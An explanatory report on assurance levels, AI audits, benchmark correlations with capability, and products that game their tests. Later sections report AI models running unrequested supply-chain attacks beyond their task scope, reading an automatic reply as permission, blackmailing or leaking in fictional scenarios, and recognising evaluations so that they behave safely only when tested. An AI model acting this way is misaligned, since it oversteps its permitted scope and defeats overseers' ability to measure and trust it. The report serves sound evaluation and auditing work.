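Janovsky and colleagues made the largest attempt to connect certificates with flaws in the certified products. They collected 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones, and wrote software that matched the products' names and versions to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. When they checked a sample by hand, nearly 90 percent of the matches were correct. They found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities.

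The type of product affects both how strictly it is checked and how many flaws it has, so this association does not show that stricter checking prevented the flaws. According to *Chain of trust*, smartcards account for 32 percent of all certificates, and 97 percent of smartcard certificates are at EAL4 or higher. A smartcard also runs far less software than an operating system, so there are fewer places where a flaw could occur.

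An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that smartcards average 0.2 known flaws and operating systems 20, whatever their level. If smartcards make up 90 percent of high-level products and 10 percent of low-level ones, and the rest are operating systems, the averages are

high level: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 20 ≈ 2.2 flaws

low level: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 20 ≈ 18 flaws

Products with low assurance levels would have about eight times as many known flaws even though the level made no difference. A fairer study would compare products of the same type and adjust for how many researchers had examined each one, since a flaw enters the database only after someone finds it.

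### From levels to standard profiles

In 2009, the American authority, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), began replacing assurance levels with standard protection profiles. NIAP now requires a product to conform exactly to an approved profile for its type. The profile specifies the required protections and the tests for each, so two laboratories should do much the same work. If a profile required a limit on password guesses, Drive A would fail until its maker added one.

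Buyers can compare products more easily under this system, and an evaluation against a fixed list of tests should be quicker. But laboratories generally examine less of the design and code than at a high EAL, and the evaluation doesn't recognize protections a maker adds beyond the profile. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria added exact conformance to the standard and kept all seven levels. A European standards catalogue lists a newer edition of the part that defines the levels, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

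Since 2014, the countries that recognise one another's certificates have had to accept them only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a profile that several countries developed together. The European Union's own scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. It uses the Common Criteria but has only two levels, "substantial" and "high". The level depends on the skill of the attacker the laboratory imitated when it looked for vulnerabilities, which is closer to what most buyers want to know than the maker's design notation.

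### Software levels in aviation

Makers of security products can often choose their assurance level, but makers of aircraft software can't. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, the level follows from the worst failure to which the software could contribute, using the same severity classes as the rest of the aircraft:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
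|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The last column makes a practical difference. After landing, panels on top of the wings rise to reduce lift. They should rise only if the wheels are on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle, but suppose a programmer writes "or" instead of "and". At Level C, testers must run every statement. One normal landing does this, and the panels rise correctly. At Level B, the decision must also come out both true and false, so testers add a case in flight with the levers forward, and the panels correctly stay down. At Level A, testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. To do this, they have to try idle levers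 in the air, and the panels rise when they shouldn't. A good test of the requirements might catch the mistake at any level, but only Level A's coverage rule requires this case.

Engineers assign aircraft software a level but no failure probability, because they could not test it for long enough to support one. Level A means that the software's failure could destroy the aircraft and that its makers have therefore checked it with great care. It does not mean that the software fails once in a billion hours.

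The method depends on someone having classified the hazard correctly and written safe requirements, and Boeing did neither for MCAS on the 737 MAX.

### Safety cases

A Common Criteria certificate and a DO-178C level both grade confidence in evidence, but neither includes an argument for why the evidence makes a whole system safe enough for a particular use. Engineers make that argument in a safety case, which divides a claim about safety into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

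For an AI agent that issues refunds, the main claim might be that it can't cost the company more than $5,000 a day. The argument would need at least three smaller claims:

- The payment system rejects refunds above the limit, as shown by repeated attempts to exceed it.
- The agent has no other way to move money, as shown by a list of its permissions.
- The agent cannot change the limit, as shown by attempts to do so with its login.

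Breaking the argument into separate claims helps reviewers find its weakest part and see how quickly doubt accumulates. If a case depends on four independent claims and a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent.

The greater danger is that people write the safety case to justify a conclusion they have already reached. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that people had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and that this assumption had undermined its safety case. The contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards open. AI developers also have a commercial reason to reach a favourable conclusion, so somebody else needs to check their safety cases.

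### Assurance levels for AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose such checks in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL). An EAL mostly reflects how much of a product's design the laboratory examined. An AAL mostly reflects how far the auditor has to trust the company:

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
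| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors test the model through the kind of interface customers use, though they can switch off some safeguards. They otherwise accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff and verify most or all of its safety cases. At AAL-3, they can examine anything they choose, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 would add inspections of computer hardware and is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between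 the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and say the most advanced developers should soon reach AAL-2. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. The lead author runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, so outsiders should check how practical the plan is.

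The proposal addresses two weaknesses of the Common Criteria. Auditors would assess the whole company, because evaluating only a narrow target can give a misleading picture. For example, a developer's public chatbot might be well protected while a model that only its staff use has fewer safeguards and more access. Findings would also lapse when the facts behind them change. A developer can alter a model's risks without retraining it, by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter, so auditors at the higher assurance levels would monitor such changes automatically.

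Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level would not mean that the company is safe. A developer that advertised "AAL-3" without the auditor's findings would be making the same mistake as a buyer who reads only "EAL5".

### Illinois audits and the White House accord

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028. The law applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

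The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Every year, an auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company the law covers, the larger fine is at most 0.6 percent of revenue.

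The framework must cover certain subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer followed its own rules even if those rules are weak. The audit clause requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but doesn't otherwise specify how much assurance they must obtain.

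TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist, and auditors have until 2028 to build it. Checking whether a developer published its reports on time will be easier than judging whether its safeguards against catastrophe are adequate.

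The White House also called for auditors, but did not make them a legal requirement. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The companies are to develop standards together.

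Deadlines were set at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against.

### Assurance without a specification

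A Common Criteria laboratory checks a product against its security target, and testers check aircraft software against written requirements. Nobody has written a complete specification of safe behaviour for a general-purpose AI model. The safe answer to even a single question about poisonous gases may depend on who is asking. If auditors use the developer's rules as the specification, a thorough audit shows only that the developer follows them.

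The following invented figures show how much an incomplete specification can cost. Suppose that there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious flaw. A limited audit finds half of the flaws that the specification covers, and a thorough audit finds 95 percent. The last column gives the chance that the model has a flaw even though the auditor found none:

| Audit | Chance of finding a flaw, if there is one | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
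|---|---|---|
| Limited, with a complete specification | 50% | 11% |
| Thorough, with a complete specification | 95% | 1% |
| Thorough, with a specification that covers half of all serious flaws | 47.5% | 12% |

The thorough audit against a specification that covers half of the serious flaws is slightly less reassuring than the limited audit against a complete specification. In practice, nobody knows what share of the serious flaws a specification covers, so the figure in the last row could be better or much worse.

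An assurance level can still have a clear meaning if the auditor attaches it to a specific claim instead of to the model. In Brundage and colleagues' example for AAL-2, auditors reproduce a company's capability tests and confirm that it followed its own release procedure. The refund limit is another claim that auditors can check without predicting everything the agent might do.

Regulators or customers could collect such claims into protection profiles, so that developers could not choose only the easy ones. A profile for agents that handle payments might require a spending limit outside the model, a log the agent cannot alter and a way for staff to disconnect the agent. This approach works less well when the harm lies in what a model tells people, because auditors then have to rely mainly on tests of the model's behaviour, and the assurance level can reflect only how carefully they ran those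 tests.

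## How far AI safety scores follow capability

Many AI safety tests consist of questions with right answers, and a model that reasons better will get more of them right, regardless of what its developer did about safety. Even a careful audit can therefore end up measuring mainly capability. To guard against safetywashing, in which capability gains are presented as safety progress, Ren and colleagues proposed checking how closely scores on each safety test correlate with general capability across many models.

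### How to calculate the correlation

General ability has no unit, so Ren and colleagues built a score from 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardised the results on each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread marks would not dominate. They then took the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that spreads the models as widely as possible:

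capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's standardised result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. Among 26 chat models, this single score captured 71 percent of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

The capability correlation is the rank correlation between this score and the safety score. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. An invented example with two benchmarks and three models shows the steps:

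| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | −1.73 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 0 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 1.73 | 50 |

Model A comes last on both scores, but B and C change places, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.8, which Ren and colleagues use as a reference point for a high correlation. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. They call any correlation below 0.4 low.

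### Results for the models of 2024

These are some of Ren and colleagues' results, with every test scored so that higher means safer. They print the results as percentages, so 0.82 here is 82 percent in their paper.

| Test | What earns a high score | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
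| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Doing little harm in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated strongly with capability. TruthfulQA scores also correlated with the amount of computing used in training (0.83), so a developer could get a better truthfulness score simply by training a larger model.

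In the table, more capable models recognised moral considerations better but behaved worse in the games. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that this reflects a difference between knowing what is right and doing it. They argue that people are bad at guessing which tests will correlate with capability, and that researchers should measure the correlation each time.

These results are out of date. The models included Llama-3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5, and developers have since changed both their models and their safety training. The estimates were also rough. With 26 independent models, a correlation of −0.50 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.75, and the uncertainty here is probably greater because several of the models came from the same families.

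A safety metric that has a strong negative correlation with capability is not independent of it either. WMDP consists of questions about dangerous subjects, and wrong answers count as safe, so it is close to a capability test with the sign reversed. Ren and colleagues don't consider it open to safetywashing, because a developer can't improve the score by making the model more capable. But models' capabilities predict their ranking on WMDP better than their ranking on MT-Bench.

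### Calibration and the Brier score

Two measures of the same property can give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Users can then tell how far to trust it.

One common measure is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score splits into two parts:

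Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the calibration term, and its square root is the root-mean-square calibration error. The second, the refinement term, does not measure calibration at all. It shrinks as p approaches 1, which favours accurate models. Suppose that two models each state the same confidence for every answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
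| Stated confidence | 60% | 95% |
| Answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Refinement term | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0925 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 5 percentage points |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B is overconfident, but Model B has much the better Brier score because it knows more.

The same thing happened with real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.201 between accuracy and calibration error. For image classifiers, the correlations were 0.985 and 0.152. The Brier score still works for comparing ways to calibrate a single model, since the model's accuracy then stays much the same. But if a company used it to compare a new model with an old one, a better score would mostly reflect the new model's higher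 accuracy.

However, the refinement term reflects some information that matters for safety as well as accuracy, and removing the term loses that information. A model that is right 60 percent of the time, but always has full confidence in its right answers and zero confidence in its wrong ones, gets a perfect Brier score of 0. Its user knows exactly which answers to discard. Model A is also right 60 percent of the time and has the same perfect calibration error, but it gives every answer 60 percent confidence, which doesn't help the user find the mistakes.

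### An audit of agent-safety tests

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied similar checks to AI agents. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models, released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and judges whether each is unsafe.

The link with capability depended on the metric used to score the answers. Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model calls harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU scores at 0.71, while specificity correlated at only 0.16. Catching an unsafe record requires working out what could go wrong, which probably takes more general ability than not flagging a harmless one.

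A model that called every record harmless would score perfectly on specificity and miss every danger, so specificity's low correlation with capability is not enough to make it the better safety measure. The model's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

R-Judge's official score, called F1, has the opposite weakness. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

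F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A model that labelled every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The audit also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Across 18 models, specificity on R-Judge had almost no correlation (0.02) with safety on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. In the first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between specificity and MMLU also fell, from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20.

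Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour. The correlation was −0.16 in an expanded set of 40 models, but there was not enough data to tell whether the relationship had really weakened. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they treat all their analyses as exploratory. A capability correlation depends on the set of models as well as the test, so researchers need to recalculate it when the models change.

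### Tests that share a label

If two tests both measure bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then left out four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on how the models formatted their answers.

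Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label correlated fairly consistently, but scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Within the labels for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with scores on capability benchmarks than with scores on other tests with the same label. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

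Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with one another, so much of the agreement among capability tests may come from a single general ability rather than from better-defined concepts. Safety tests may also reasonably disagree because they measure different things. Desai and colleagues compare them with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five separate signs that need not rise and fall together. A model could be fair in hiring decisions and still tell offensive jokes, and a test of each would measure something real. It would be a mistake to report only one of them as the model's "bias score".

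Some of the agreement came from the scoring method. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree with one another, and sharing this type of judge predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a concept did. A developer could therefore take matching results on three safety tests as confirmation when the tests share little more than a type of judge.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, may be partly a reasoning test. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a capability correlation of −0.37 for questions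 like the one about the gym and 0.77 for questions whose text gives the answer. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only measure of bias for a new commercial model.

Refusal and over-refusal behaved as two separate things, although models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such relationship, so this relationship, too, seems to depend on the choice of models and prompts.

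### Whether a safety test should be independent of capability

Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers design safety tests whose scores have a low correlation with capability. They argue that if a property improves whenever developers train larger models, it will improve without safety research, so safety researchers can do more good by working on problems that persist or get worse. A test that doesn't reward capability also makes safetywashing harder.

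The trouble with this criterion is that a useless test can meet it, like a speed test that every car passes. Random noise in the scores also weakens a correlation, roughly as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the safety score × reliability of the capability score)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a score that is not noise. Suppose the true correlation between safety and capability is 0.8, the capability score has no noise, and three-quarters of the variation in the safety score is noise. The safety score's reliability is then 0.25, and the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, which is borderline low by Ren and colleagues' standard. A developer could therefore make the safety test look more independent of capability by asking fewer questions, because a shorter test gives a noisier score.

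A precise test whose scores have a low correlation with capability may still cover the wrong dangers. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks with fixed triggers, while just two tested for unforeseen kinds of failure.

A test can measure safety even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A beam's safety factor, for example, rises with its strength. An AI medical assistant that recognises more of the dangerous drug combinations will protect more patients, even if its score on a test of this skill only reflects how much medicine it knows. A hospital should therefore prefer the assistant with the higher score, but it can't infer from the score that the developer worked harder on safety, or that the assistant will behave well when safety depends on something other than knowledge.

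The hospital would also be choosing among models that are more similar in capability than the ones researchers use to calculate these correlations. If the correlation is 0.8 across models of every size, and the candidates differ only a quarter as much in capability, the correlation among them falls to about 0.3, and other differences between the models account for more of the variation in their safety scores. Among the more capable models that Wang and colleagues tested, the share of decisions without blackmail or leaks ranged from 1 to 100 percent.

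A better use of the correlation is to adjust safety scores for capability. If models of a certain capability average 70 on a safety test and one of them scores 80, the extra 10 points are better evidence of safety work than the full 80. Wang and colleagues made this kind of adjustment and found that AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance in a separate test. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they should agree, and general knowledge doesn't explain the agreement. But the study covered only 19 models from eight developers, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97.

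An adjusted score is useful for judging a developer's effort but not for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous, as Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be.

### Two OpenAI models in the same simulation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared successive OpenAI models in a test that involved both ability and propensity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI counted how often each model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task, which nobody had asked it to do:

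| Model | Runs with a completed, unrequested attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI ran the test in a simulation before Astra's release and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the rates don't reflect what customers would see. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

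Astra is also much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's hardest simulated network has no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra took control of it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. However, a configuration error had given the models more access than AISI intended.

The rate of completed attacks is the product of two others:

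completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models had attempted an attack in 30 percent of runs, and Sol had succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all, they would have succeeded in about 6 and 29 percent of runs, with the whole difference due to ability. That is probably not what happened, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models. But some of that activity also takes skill, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the increase is due to a change in propensity. Three models are also too few to establish a trend, since three rates would steadily rise or fall in order of release one time in three by chance.

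OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion, calling Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Both results could be correct, since a model may behave better in ordinary programming work and worse when it has an opportunity to attack a target. Either result could also be misleading if the models realised they were in a simulation, a possibility AISI names as the main limitation of its own test.

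Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs both factors in the formula, because one can't replace the other. The rate of completed attacks is closer to the harm a model would do without safeguards, while the rate of attempts indicates whether training has changed what the model tends to do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model took control of AISI's hardest network in a median of 15.4 hours, down from 42.6. If the two models attempted unrequested attacks equally often, the newer one could still complete more of them before anyone noticed.

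## Products built or trained to pass the test

A separate safety metric is useful only if a product behaves in the test as it does in use, so it matters that Astra may have recognised AISI's simulation. Even products much simpler than an AI model have failed to meet this condition. Carmakers strengthened the side of the car that a crash test struck, and Volkswagen programmed its diesels to run cleanly only during emissions tests.

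### Cars strengthened on one side

IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012. It put the barrier on the driver's side because every car has a driver but many carry no passenger. At first, about 10 percent of the vehicles it tested earned a good rating and 40 percent a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). By mid-2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

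IIHS then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives these results:

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Intrusion into the cabin, compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
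| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door came open, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, only these two vehicles looked different on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, so an inspection would not have revealed their weakness.

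Some of the vehicles would probably have done worse in any second test, because IIHS had picked only those that did well in the first. Cars are also slightly asymmetrical, because the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals help brace the driver's side. These effects could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but they could hardly explain an extra 13 inches.

Another check suggests that the test itself shaped the designs. IIHS also ran the moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so carmakers who sell the same model worldwide have a reason to protect both sides, but only IIHS ran the small overlap test.

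IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so doing this wasn't cheating. Drivers did benefit, but a buyer who assumed that a good rating also covered the passenger would have been wrong about most of these SUVs.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award. Ten of the first 13 cars earned a good rating, one acceptable and two marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). These were midsize cars, so they and the SUVs don't make a clean before-and-after comparison. Among the SUVs, the Forester kept its marginal rating through the 2018 model year. But by March 2023, almost every vehicle IIHS tested had a good rating on both sides. It is harder to establish whether fewer passengers die as a result. IIHS left passengers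 out of its study of deaths because the passenger seat is so often empty.

### The diesels that recognised their test

In a case about pollution rather than crashes, Volkswagen's cars detected when they were being tested. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on real roads. The engineers fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around Californian cities, motorways and hills (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

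On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In a California state laboratory, the same two cars had emitted about a half and a third of the limit, respectively, so the first car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both cars as Volkswagens.

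The road measurements did not show what caused the gap. Hills and traffic make an engine work harder, and the third car, which met the limit on most routes, emitted about ten times the limit on the hilly one. But the road tests started with a warm engine and the laboratory test with a cold one, which should have made the cars cleaner on the road. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three vehicles.

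In testimony to Congress, the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2015), described a software "switch" in Volkswagen cars that used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to sense whether the car was in a test. During a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down or off, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States. Volkswagen admitted to 11 million worldwide.

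Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the software, just as more fault-injection trials can't reveal a weakness to a type of fault that engineers don't inject.

### Emissions tests on the road

A week after the EPA accused Volkswagen, it wrote to carmakers that it would add other tests to its standard ones. The letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), says that the EPA may use any driving pattern and conditions that a car could reasonably meet in normal use. The letter doesn't specify which, so carmakers can't program cars in advance to recognise the added tests.

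European regulators already knew that diesels were dirtier on the road than in the lab, and had begun developing a road test in 2011. The problem went far beyond Volkswagen. The ICCT collected road measurements of 541 diesel cars from government tests across Europe. Cars built to the older of two recent standards averaged 4.1 times their emissions limit.

The road test, compulsory for new models since September 2017, uses portable equipment to measure a car's emissions in real traffic on urban, rural and motorway roads. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reports that diesels built to the newer standard had averaged about 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, against a laboratory limit of 80. The road test at first allowed 168, and by November 2018 German buyers could choose among 463 types of diesel that met it. *On-Road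 Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles*, a study by the European Commission's research centre, found that the test had forced carmakers to fit effective exhaust treatment. Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not?*, report that emissions from the latest diesels are extremely low, in some cases close to zero.

The European road test excludes temperatures below −7 °C and aggressive driving. The Court of Auditors warns that carmakers may optimise their cars for the permitted conditions while emissions stay high outside them. The Court suggests that testing cars in use beyond those conditions could reduce this risk.

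### Design, instruction and learning

A product can do better in a test than in use for three reasons. Its maker may design it to suit the test, as carmakers did when they strengthened only the tested side of their cars. The maker may program it to detect the test, as Volkswagen did. Or, if the product is a system that learns, it may learn to tell tests from ordinary use.

An AI developer could do what the carmakers did by training a model on questions like those in a well-known safety benchmark. It could also copy Volkswagen by adding a filter that works only during an audit. Both involve a deliberate decision, and an investigator might find evidence of it in an email or a line of code.

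Training can produce a model that behaves safely only in tests, even if nobody decided to build one. Suppose a developer penalises a model for harmful acts during training, but most of the situations in which it could do harm are invented and look artificial. The model may learn to avoid harm everywhere, or only in situations that look artificial. Both behaviours earn the same reward, and the developer may not know which one the model has learned. More capable models may be more likely to learn to avoid harm only in artificial situations, because they are better at noticing signs of a test.

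Since 2016, Europe has required carmakers to declare every condition in which a car changes how it controls its emissions, a rule introduced in response to the Volkswagen scandal. An AI developer could similarly declare its filters and instructions, but if its model has learned to tell tests from ordinary use without the developer knowing, the developer can't declare that.

### How much evaluation awareness distorts a score

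Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. The rise would fit with awareness growing with ability, but one run is not enough to separate greater ability from other effects of training. The researchers also found that models were less likely to act covertly against their instructions when they reasoned that they were being tested, which suggests that awareness changes behaviour.

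How far this distorts a safety score depends on how often the model recognises the test:

measured harm rate = q × (rate when aware) + (1 − q) × (rate when unaware)

where q is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. Suppose that a test measures a harm rate of 1 percent and that the model never does harm when it is aware:

| Runs in which the model recognises the test | Harm rate in the other runs |
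|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02% |
| 20.6% | 1.26% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

The distortion is smaller than the sampling error of most tests at 20.6 percent, but at 90 percent the model is ten times as dangerous as it appears.

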